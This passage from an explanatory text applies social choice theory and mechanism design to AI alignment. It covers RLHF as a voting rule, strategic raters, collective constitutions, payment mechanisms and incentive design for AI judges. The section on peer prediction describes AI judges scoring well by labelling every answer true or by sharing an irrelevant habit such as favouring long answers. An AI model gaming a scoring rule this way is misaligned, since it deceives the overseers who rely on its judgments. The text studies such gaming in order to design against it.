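Preferences sometimes have a structure that rules out cycles, so the procedure does not have to handle every possible ranking. Suppose three developers vote on how long to test an AI system before release, and their ideal periods are one, three and six months. If each developer likes a period less the further it is from their ideal, their preferences are *single-peaked*. The second and third developers then prefer three months to any shorter period, and the first and second prefer it to any longer one, so three months wins every majority vote. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never cycles and the middle voter's ideal wins.

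This solution gives up unrestricted domain, so the procedure may fail a group whose preferences are not single-peaked. The families are such a group, because each rule is some family's last choice, and with three options in a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. Discussion may help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Christian List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked.

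The families could also consider how much each stands to gain or lose. If Family 2 would go hungry under Equal, its loss might outweigh the other families' mild preference for Equal over Need. This drops Arrow's assumption that a procedure can use only rankings, which he built into his framework instead of listing as a condition. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the procedure must also compare the strength of preferences between people, not just measure it for each person. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of one family's gain makes up for another's loss, although Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

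As a less demanding alternative, each family could grade each rule "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the group could rank the rules by their median grade. This method meets all five conditions when they are adapted to grades, but if people have very different standards for a "good" rule, a result similar to Arrow's applies.

Most practical voting rules give up independence. In a *Borda count*, each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it, and the option with the most points wins. The result for two options can then depend on how people rank a third, and different sensible rules can give different results. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate this with 23 voters:

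| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The same ballots can elect any of the three options, depending on how they are counted. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If the voters eliminate the option with the fewest first places, C is dropped and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Under ranked pairs, the options are compared two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), and discarding the narrowest of these majorities makes B the winner.

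Relaxing the demand for an orderly ranking achieves less. A group might allow A to tie with B and B with C while A still beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that if the other conditions hold, some set of people can impose whatever its members all prefer, and each member has a veto. If that set includes everybody, the group can easily end up with no rule.

### When misreporting pays

So far the families have reported their rankings honestly. Suppose they add a fourth rule, drawing lots each day (Lottery), and use a Borda count, which here gives 4 points for a first choice down to 1 for a last. Family 1 ranks the rules Equal, Need, History, Lottery, and the other two families rank them Need, Equal, History, Lottery. Need wins with 11 points to Equal's 10. But if Family 1 pretends that Need is its last choice, Need drops to 9 points and Equal wins.

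The others can do the same to Equal. If all three families rank their favorite's main rival last, History ties with Need for first place at 9 points each, although everybody prefers both Need and Equal to History. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered critics who raised this kind of problem by saying he had designed his scheme for honest people.

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that other voting rules have the same weakness. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, every rule that picks a single winner either makes somebody a dictator or sometimes rewards somebody for misreporting their ranking. A rule that never rewards misreporting is called *incentive compatible*.

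When preferences are single-peaked, a suitable voting rule can also remove the incentive to misreport them. Suppose the three developers adopt the middle of the periods they ask for. The developer that wants six months gains nothing by asking for sixty, because the middle request is still three. The developer that wants one month could change the result only by asking for more than three, which would move the result further from what it wants. Payments can also remove the incentive to misreport in some settings.

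### Majorities that reject what their reasons imply

A group often adopts a principle together with reasons, so that it can apply them to new cases. Suppose a board of three has to decide whether a developer must delay releasing a system. All three agree that the developer must delay if and only if the system could cause serious harm and further testing would reveal the danger.

| | Could it cause serious harm? | Would testing reveal the danger? | Delay the release? |
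|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 1986, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed how such problems arise in courts, and in 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised this *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit proved that no procedure always gives consistent results on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of judgments, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone.

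If the board votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them, it delays the release against the wishes of two members. If it votes only on the conclusion, the release goes ahead, but the board has no majority view of the reasons to apply to the next case. Voting on the reasons keeps the board consistent over time, but it gives members a reason to misreport their views. Member 2, who opposes the delay, could prevent it by denying that the system is dangerous.

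### Training on human preferences as a vote

AI developers face the same problems when they train a chatbot on many people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to score responses to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. When raters disagree, the scores implicitly set how much each rater's preferences count.

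Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this decision is essentially a Borda count. If data is unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, the usual training method matches each response's predicted average win rate to its actual one, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Response C is a clumsier paraphrase of B.

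| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to both of the others. If the developer had left out C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40, so adding C, a slightly worse copy of B, makes B the winner. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases can influence what a chatbot learns. A proposed remedy gives near-copies less weight, but someone has to decide how similar answers must be to count as near-copies.

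Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Although this step looks like data cleaning, it changes the outcome, because A wins both of its contests and now gets the highest score.

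A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, using one set of parameters for all of them. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model with a simple linear scoring formula can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the second, because the parameters that best fit the rest of the data may get that comparison wrong. A Borda count always ranks the unanimously preferred response higher.

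Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use *social choice theory*, the field that grew out of Arrow's work, to decide deliberately and openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Standard training assumes that all raters are reporting the same preferences with some noise, and so treats disagreement as error. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way citizens' assemblies choose members, and letting a chatbot give several answers to a contested question. They expect the result to be fairer and more widely accepted, and more accurate on factual matters because a diverse group is less likely to miss something.

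There is a strong case for choosing the voting rule openly, because training on pooled judgments applies some rule whether or not anyone has chosen it. However, the theory does not identify one best rule, as the example with 23 voters shows. The expected benefits have also not yet been tested on actual models.

### How much welfare a comparison hides

A comparison shows which response a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 20 percent of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80 percent value B at 0.1 and A at 0. A's average value is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. Suppose also that raters pick their preferred response more reliably when the difference matters more to them, so that the minority picks A about 99 percent of the time and the majority picks B about 62 percent. Each response then wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, and the win rates don't show that A's average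 value is two and a half times B's.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad such losses can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. Values run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β controls how reliably raters choose the response they prefer. The example above uses a β of 5. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

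(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from its starting behaviour, the worst case for standard RLHF is greater than this figure but at most its square.

| β | Chance of choosing the better response when the difference is 1 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
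| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees weaken as raters become more reliable, because a rater who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is.

Developers usually keep the chatbot close to its starting behaviour during training, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, almost all comparisons are between a third response, C, and either A or B. Most people love C and mildly like A, while a tiny minority loves B. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. If the chatbot almost never produced C at the start, it can only shift between A and B, and it learns to produce B, which hardly anyone wants. The example depends on raters seeing a very different mix of responses from the one the chatbot produces. It is an open question how bad the loss can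 be when the two mixes match.

An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without this constraint. It treats training as a game between two versions of the chatbot, in which each is rewarded for responses that people prefer to the other's, and looks for an equilibrium. In the families' cycle, the equilibrium is to pick each rule a third of the time. A chatbot can vary its answers this way, but a random choice suits a group less well when it needs one stable rule.

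These figures are worst cases, not losses measured in actual chatbots. Developers may be able to avoid some of the loss by asking each rater for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater provide enough information to optimise any chosen measure of group welfare.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Raters who care about the result may also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one such rater can make an existing training method deliver almost none of the achievable welfare. In the paper's example, the rater reports a strong preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

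Removing the incentive to misreport can also greatly reduce welfare. The researchers use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, any method under which honesty is always best achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Such a method has to follow a single rater or choose between two fixed options. With 20 raters, it might satisfy one and give the other 19 nothing.

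They propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the middle value for each feature, much as the three developers took the middle testing period. Raters then nearly always do best by answering honestly, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But this works only if training can adjust each feature independently, for example by making a chatbot more cautious without making it less helpful.

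Later work qualifies the danger. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers raters whose choices are not random, so that they can misreport which response they prefer but not how strongly. In that limiting case, RLHF becomes a kind of issue-by-issue vote in which raters do best by answering honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate than a Borda count, and richer forms of feedback. These results are theoretical and don't show how often raters actually try to steer a model. Somebody paid by the task has little reason to, but an organised group of users might.

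### Principles written by the public

In *constitutional AI*, a developer gives a model a written list of principles, and the model uses them to judge and revise responses during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to get such a list from the public. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The voting software identified two groups with different opinions, and the researchers favoured statements with broad support in both. They then merged and reworded these statements into principles and used the principles to train a model.

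The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's list did as well on language and mathematics tests as the one trained on Anthropic's. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step toward more democratic AI, but notes that it is still a kind of majority rule. Looking for support in both groups gives the smaller group some protection, but not a minority too small to form its own group. People also voted on each statement separately, which is how the board above contradicted itself. Anthropic's researchers could remove contradictions when they rewrote the statements, but that gave them some power to decide what the public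 had said.

A model may also fail to follow the principles it is given. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how far a model trained this way follows each principle in its list. A different approach, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), has the public choose general objectives and experts write the detailed rules to achieve them. In a trial on mental health questions, an estimated 96 percent of the US public supported the objectives.

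### Do the theorems prove too much?

Agreement on that scale suggests an objection to the impossibility theorems. Clubs, courts and parliaments adopt principles all the time, so a theorem that seems to rule this out may rest on conditions that are too strict. The political scientist William Riker, by contrast, took Arrow's result to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion.

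Critics attack independence more than any other condition. Gerry Mackie points out that in the 2000 US presidential election, independence would have made voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. In slides for a talk at the ICMS, a mathematics centre in Edinburgh, the economist Eric Maskin also argues that independence is too strong. With a weaker version and some standard conditions on majority voting, the impossibility no longer holds, and the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions.

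Cycles may also be uncommon. If three people rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 percent, produce a cycle, and people who talk to one another seldom have random preferences.

The critics are right that the theorems do not show that groups can't agree. Arrow's theorem concerns what a procedure can guarantee for every possible set of preferences, not how often the procedure will fail. But groups that agree have usually given something up. Anthropic's researchers looked for statements with broad support, which left out the most divisive questions. *Chain of Alignment* got near-unanimous support for general objectives by leaving the details to experts. Even Maskin's solution leaves the group with a rule that rewards misreporting.

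If a group's principle comes down to a single number, such as months of testing, few methods work better than taking the middle request. If it doesn't, the members should agree on a voting rule before they know which principle each rule would favour. In the example with 23 voters, the supporters of A, B and C can each name a respectable method under which their side wins, so once the ballots are in, none of them has much reason to accept a different one.

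## Designing rules when the parties' interests are private

Whether a group should adopt a principle at all depends on how much each party would gain or lose, so taking the middle request can't settle it. Often only the party itself knows that amount. Suppose a shared testing standard is worth +50 to Firm A, +20 to Firm B and −40 to Firm C, a total gain of 30. If a regulator asked the firms for these figures and added up the answers, A and B would have a reason to overstate their gains, and C would have a reason to overstate its loss.

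If the designer of a set of rules knew which outcome was best, it could simply order it. Usually it doesn't know, and the parties who do know have their own reasons to distort what they report. *Mechanism design* is the search for rules that work despite those incentives. Most game theory starts from a game and works out how people will play it. *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) describes design as the reverse, where the designer starts from a goal and looks for a *mechanism* whose equilibria achieve it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' reports or actions into an outcome.

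In Maskin's example, an energy authority has to choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They know whether they care mostly about the present (state 1) or the future (state 2), but the authority does not.

| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | What the authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| **State 2** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

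The authority could ask both for the state and toss a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2, and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. The authority ends up tossing the coin every time and is right half the time. It does better if it changes what happens when the reports disagree:

| | Bob reports state 1 | Bob reports state 2 |
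|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports state 1** | oil | coal |
| **Alice reports state 2** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does best to report state 1 whatever Alice reports. Alice then gets oil if she reports honestly, but nuclear, her last choice, if she lies. In state 2, Alice does best to report state 2 whatever Bob reports. Bob then gets gas if he reports honestly, but nuclear, his last choice, if he lies. The authority gets the outcome it wants in both states without learning the state for itself.

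### Why honest reports are enough

In Maskin's own version, Alice chooses "Top" or "Bottom" and Bob chooses "Left" or "Right", with the same four results. Renaming these moves as reports of the state does not change the game. The *revelation principle* generalises this. If a mechanism achieves some result in equilibrium, another mechanism achieves the same result by asking the parties to report their interests, with honest reporting as an equilibrium.

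A complicated auction in which each bidder hires a clerk shows why. The bidder tells the clerk how much it values the item, and the clerk makes the bids that the bidder would have made at that value. If a bidder could gain by lying to its clerk, it could also have gained by bidding differently in the original auction, so its bids there could not have been part of an equilibrium.

The revelation principle makes it possible to prove that no set of rules has the desired properties. Nobody could check every possible auction, vote and contract, but a theorist who shows that no honest-reporting mechanism has those properties has ruled out every other mechanism too. Novikov (2026) notes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that the principle can fail if a party's equilibrium moves depend on others' private information, and that it guarantees an honest equilibrium but not that this equilibrium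 is the only one.

### Paying for changing the decision

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out honest voting in most cases, but it does not cover rules with payments. Edward Clarke described such a rule in 1971, and it would work for the three firms. Each firm reports its value, and the group adopts the standard if the total is positive. A firm whose report changes the decision then pays what the change costs the other firms.

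| Firm | Report | Total of the other reports | Decision without this firm | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +50 | −20 | reject | 20 |
| **B** | +20 | +10 | adopt | 0 |
| **C** | −40 | +70 | adopt | 0 |

Without A, the other two would have rejected the standard, and adopting it leaves them a combined 20 worse off. A therefore pays 20 and comes out 30 ahead. If A had reported 500, it would still have paid 20, and if it had reported less than 20, it would have lost a standard it wanted. C could block the standard only by claiming a loss of more than 70, and it would then pay 70 to avoid a loss of 40.

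The same reasoning works for any values. Let v be what adoption is really worth to a firm, and S the total of the other firms' reports. Counting the payment, the firm ends with

v + S − max(S, 0) if the group adopts the standard, and −max(S, 0) if it doesn't.

The firm cannot affect max(S, 0), so it wants the group to adopt the standard exactly when v + S is positive. An honest report produces that decision whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

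However, the 20 has to leave the group. If the firms shared it equally, each would get back about 6.7. C could then claim a loss of 69 instead of 40. The group would still adopt the standard, but A would pay 49 and B 19, which would raise C's share to about 22.7. B could also gain by understating its value, since this would increase what A pays. Any refund that depends on a firm's own report gives it a reason to misreport. The firms could burn the money or give it to a charity that none of them cares about, but either way they would lose part of what they gained by making the right decision.

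### When parties can refuse

C loses 40 under Clarke's rule and gets no compensation, so it would leave if it could. A different mechanism can keep all payments within the group if honesty only has to be each party's best strategy on average, given its beliefs about the others. But Novikov notes that this mechanism generally can't also guarantee that every party wants to take part.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can prevent worthwhile deals even between two parties. Suppose Firm A would benefit if Firm B adopted a safeguard, and is willing to pay B to adopt it. Only A knows its benefit and only B knows its cost, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The deal should go ahead whenever the benefit is greater than the cost. No mechanism can ensure this if it must also make honest reporting an equilibrium, leave neither firm expecting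 to lose by taking part, and use no outside money.

Clarke's approach would pay B more than it collects from A. If the benefit is 70 and the cost is 40, A would pay 40 and B would receive 70, so neither could improve its price by misreporting. Somebody else would have to supply the missing 30, which is the whole gain from the deal. Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism in this example allows the deal only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25. That happens in 28 percent of cases, although the deal would be worth making in 50 percent. The deals that go ahead still bring 84 percent of the possible gain.

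Larger groups do much worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They proved that if the parties' values are private and independent, under very mild conditions the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the proposal is worthwhile.

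Suppose a group is considering a shared safety laboratory that costs 2 per member. Each member values it at 1 or 5, with equal chances, so the average value of 3 exceeds the cost. A member that values the laboratory at 1 will refuse to pay more than 1. A member that values it at 5 can claim to value it at 1, which only slightly reduces the chance that the group builds it, by an amount Δ. Such a member will therefore pay at most 5Δ more, on average, than a member that values the laboratory at 1. Given the cost, these limits mean that the chance of building the laboratory is at most 2Δ. One report has the most influence when the other members are evenly split, which becomes rarer as the group grows.

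| Members | Chance that the laboratory is worth building | Highest possible chance that the group builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 97% | 49% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 16% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 5% |

A voluntary regime can therefore fail even if nearly everyone would gain from it, however skilful the negotiators are. If the regime needs everybody's consent, it has a better chance with a few large parties than with hundreds. A government can also bind those who refuse, as Clarke's rule binds C, but the regime is then no longer voluntary.

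A third possibility is to exclude members that don't pay. If the laboratory charges a fee of 4.5, members that value it at 5 will pay. In a large group, they make up about half the members, so the fees bring in about 2.25 per member of the whole group, which covers the cost. The other members go without, although letting them in would cost nothing.

The assumption that values are independent also matters. The burden of a safety test is probably similar for AI developers that build similar systems, so a regulator could use one developer's report to check another's. Novikov notes that when values are related, a designer can, in theory, usually keep the parties from profiting from their private information. But many economists take that result as a sign that the theory relies too heavily on the designer knowing exactly how the values are related.

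### Rules for parties that know one another

Rivals often know more about each other than a regulator knows about any of them, as Alice and Bob did. In the 1970s, Maskin asked which rules a designer can implement in this situation, meaning that every Nash equilibrium of the mechanism gives the outcome the rule prescribes. He found that the rule has to be *monotonic*. Suppose the rule picks outcome a in one state, and that in a second state no one has moved any other outcome above a in their ranking. A monotonic rule must then pick a in the second state too.

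Suppose a mechanism produces outcome *a* as an equilibrium in the first state, so nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own move. If *a* has not fallen relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking, nobody can gain by changing their move in the second state either. The same moves are therefore still an equilibrium and still produce *a*, even if the rule now selects a different outcome.

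Maskin also proved a partial converse. With at least three parties, a designer can implement any monotonic rule that satisfies *no veto power*, which means that the rule picks an outcome whenever everyone, or everyone but one, ranks it first. This condition holds when at least three parties are dividing goods and each wants more for itself, because no two of them agree on the best division. A third party also helps the authority identify who departed from the plan, because the two that followed it still agree with each other. If there are only Alice and Bob and they contradict each other, the authority can't tell which of them departed.

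### Solomon's problem

In the Bible, two women claim the same child, and King Solomon orders his men to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give the child to the other, and he concludes that she is the mother. The trick works because the other woman agrees to the killing. If she had made the same plea, Solomon could not have used their answers to tell which woman was the mother.

Pauly (2018), in *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms*, gives rankings for two women, Anne and Bess:

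| | Anne's ranking | Bess's ranking | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anne is the mother** | Anne gets the child, Bess gets the child, death | Bess gets the child, death, Anne gets the child | Anne gets the child |
| **Bess is the mother** | Anne gets the child, death, Bess gets the child | Bess gets the child, Anne gets the child, death | Bess gets the child |

When Anne is the mother, Solomon's rule gives her the child. If Bess is the mother instead, Anne still ranks getting the child first, while Bess moves "Anne gets the child" from last place to above the child's death. That outcome has not fallen relative to any other in either woman's ranking, so a monotonic rule would have to give Anne the child in this case too. Solomon's rule gives the child to Bess, so it is not monotonic, and no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium using these three outcomes.

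Payments can avoid this problem by adding outcomes that the true and false claimants value differently. Pauly replaces the child with a painting. Suppose the painting is worth 100 to its owner and 40 to the other woman. The king first asks Anne whether it is hers. If she says no, Bess gets it free. If Anne says yes, the king asks Bess, and if Bess says no, Anne gets it free. If both claim it, Bess gets the painting but pays 70, and Anne pays a fine of 1.

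We can solve this game by working backwards from the last move. If Anne is the owner, Bess won't pay 70 for something worth 40 to her, so she says no and Anne keeps the painting. If Bess is the owner, she would pay 70. Anne foresees this and says no to avoid the fine. In both cases the owner gets the painting and nobody pays anything. Each woman's plan is best from every point in the game onwards, which makes it a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*.

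The design depends on Anne trusting Bess to be rational. Ponti (2000), in *Splitting the Baby in Two*, analyses a nearly identical mechanism by Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Ma and finds that it also has bad Nash equilibria. If Anne is the owner but believes that Bess will claim the painting regardless, she gives it up to avoid the fine. Bess would lose 30 by carrying out the threat, but she never has to because Anne gives up the painting first. Ponti shows that players who gradually shift toward strategies that have earned more can settle into this equilibrium. He also cites laboratory tests by Elbittar and Kagel in which two related mechanisms failed to produce the predicted behaviour.

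Ponti repairs the mechanism with a lottery, so that neither woman has to worry about an irrational threat. If both claim the painting, the king picks one at random, and she must buy it for 70. With even odds, the owner expects to gain 15 and always does better by claiming. The other woman expects to lose 15, so she gives up.

More elaborate sequential mechanisms can implement almost any rule, monotonic or not, if the parties know everything about one another. But Novikov cites a result by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that when the rule is not monotonic, even tiny doubts about what others know can give such mechanisms bad equilibria.

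Using money also assumes that the rightful claimant would pay more. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (2022) questions this assumption in the original story, and it is just as doubtful when a rich company and a poor one both claim that a safety rule should favour them. A slight preference for honesty among the parties could help instead. Kartik and Tercieux show in *Implementation with Evidence* that such a preference allows a designer to implement some rules that are not monotonic.

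### Scoring AI judges without an answer key

A company that uses AI models to check other models' answers has a problem like Solomon's, because it may not know which answers are true. If it rewarded two AI judges simply for agreeing, both could score perfectly by calling every answer true. *Peer prediction* scores reports against other reports in a way that rewards honesty. Baiting Chen and colleagues applied it to language models in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025). One model generates answers, several others judge them, and the judges adjust their behaviour according to their scores.

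Their score builds on a formula by Yuqing Kong. In the simplest case, two judges label the same answers true or false. The formula multiplies the number of answers both call true by the number both call false. It then subtracts the number only the first judge calls true times the number only the second calls true. The table shows this calculation for ten answers.

| How the judges behave | Both say true | Both say false | Only the first says true | Only the second says true | Result |
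|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest and mostly accurate | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| The second always says true | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The second reverses its honest answers | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −15 |
| Both call long answers true | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A judge earns nothing if it always gives the same label, and nothing on average if it guesses. But Kong's method multiplies the results from two batches of answers, so a judge that reverses every label scores as well as an honest one. To tell the two apart, the company would need a few answers it can check.

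Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the judges' behaviour converges to an honest equilibrium, and they report more accurate answers on several benchmarks. The case in the last row of the table is the greater danger, because judges that share an irrelevant habit can outscore honest ones. Chen and colleagues drew their judges from different underlying models, which makes shared habits less likely, but models trained on similar text may still share some.

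### Designers who cheat and parties who collude

These mechanisms also depend on the designer following its own rules. Under Clarke's rule, an organiser that keeps the payments could tell Firm A that C had reported −69 and charge A 49 instead of 20. A would still gain 1 from the standard and could not detect the lie without seeing C's report. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a mechanism *credible* if the organiser can't gain by breaking the rules undetected. As Novikov reports, they proved that a revenue-maximising auction can't be credible if it uses a single round of bids and makes honesty a dominant strategy. An open auction with rising bids solves the problem, and a group using Clarke's rule could similarly publish every report.

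A designer may also be tempted to use what it learns against the parties later. Soviet planners based factories' new targets on their past output, so managers had a reason to limit production. If a regulator tightens the rules for developers that report low testing costs, developers likewise have a reason to make testing look expensive.

Parties can gain by cheating together even when none gains by cheating alone. Suppose the standard would cost C 200 instead of 40, so the group should reject it. If A alone reports +300, the standard passes, but A pays 180. If A and B both report +300, either report is enough to outweigh C's loss, so neither changes the decision by itself. A and B therefore pay nothing, and C loses 200.

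Some designs resist collusion better than others. In *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma*, Mihara (2011) proposes that anyone who enters without a rival gets the item free. If several enter, each pays a small fee, and the highest bidder gets the item at the second-highest bid. A claimant who knows that someone else values the item more stays out, because they would pay the fee and lose. The fee cannot exceed the gap between the two highest values. Mihara proves that no pair can profit by coordinating their moves or bribing each other. An earlier mechanism by Wojciech Olszewski lacks this protection because the designer sometimes pays the claimants.

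### Fines that weaken moral motives

A mechanism can also change what the parties care about. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six centres fined parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled in those centres but did not rise in the other four. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept coming late as often as they had under the fine.

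Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered the possibility that the fine showed parents that nothing worse would happen to them. Either way, the centres would have done better with no fine than with a small one.

The size of an incentive seems to matter. In a second experiment from the same year, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students a 50-question test. Students answered about 28 questions correctly with no bonus, about 23 when paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, and about 35 when paid a whole shekel.

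Later evidence is mixed. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson reported in 2008 that offering Swedish women about $7 to become blood donors reduced the share who agreed from 52 to 30 percent, while men showed no significant change. But in 2013 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of actual blood donation and found that 18 of 19 incentives had increased it. In 2012 Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's moral motives but sometimes strengthened them. A fine can strengthen them, for example, when people see it as the group's own judgment against free riders.

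In the ten-party example, a party gains 3.5 by defecting. If it would give up 4 to avoid feeling bad about defecting, it complies without a fine. A fine of 3 that stopped it feeling bad would leave it 0.5 better off by defecting, so the fine would have to be above 3.5 to keep it complying. The day-care centres' experience suggests that withdrawing the fine might not bring the feeling back. A steerer who is unsure how the parties will react should therefore try a fine on a few of them before imposing it on everyone.

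## Payments, contracts and mediators that change the game

A designer who runs an auction or a vote can write its rules from scratch, but many who want to steer a group have less power. For example, a foundation that wants AI developers to adopt a testing standard may know roughly what each would gain or lose by adopting it, but it can only offer them money because it has no power to forbid anything or fine anyone.

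In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) work out what such an outsider can achieve by promising payments that depend on what the parties do. The outsider can never take money from the parties. It must be able to see what each party does, and the parties must trust it to pay. It assumes only that no party picks an option when another is never worse for that party and sometimes better.

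In their example, two users each choose between a fast service and a slow one. A user alone on the fast service gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half as much. The outsider wants them to use different services, so it promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. User 1 now does best to choose the fast service and user 2 the slow one, whatever the other does. Since they end up on different services, the outsider pays nothing.

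### The price of an outcome

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least an outsider must pay to bring about an outcome is the sum of what each party could gain by deviating from it alone, counting zero for any party that could gain nothing.

In the original ten-party example, a party that defects from full compliance gets 9 instead of 5.5. Each of the ten could gain 3.5 this way, so the outsider has to pay 35 in every round for full compliance. It can achieve this by promising 3.5 to each complier, and slightly more if anybody else defects, to break the tie.

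If only compliers receive the benefit, the price falls to 0, because a party that left when all ten complied would lose 5.5. The difficulty was that the first four compliers lose out until a fifth joins. The outsider could respond by promising 4 to every complier if fewer than five comply.

| Others who comply | Gain from complying, no promise | Gain from complying, with the promise |
|---|---|---|
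| 0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Complying is now better in every row, so all ten comply and the outsider pays nothing. The parties still have to believe the promise. If exactly four complied, the outsider would owe 16, and a party that doubts the outsider would pay has the same reason to wait as before.

In general, an outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, and this includes bad equilibria. Someone who wanted the standard to fail could promise 6 to each party that stays out while four or more others comply. Staying out would then always be better, and this promise would also cost nothing.

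### Parties that learn by trial

Perfectly rational parties react to a promise as soon as they hear it, but people and programs often learn from experience instead. Game theorists use the idea of *regret* to describe many kinds of such learning. A party's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever the others do. Simple rules achieve this, such as choosing an option more often the more it would have earned so far.

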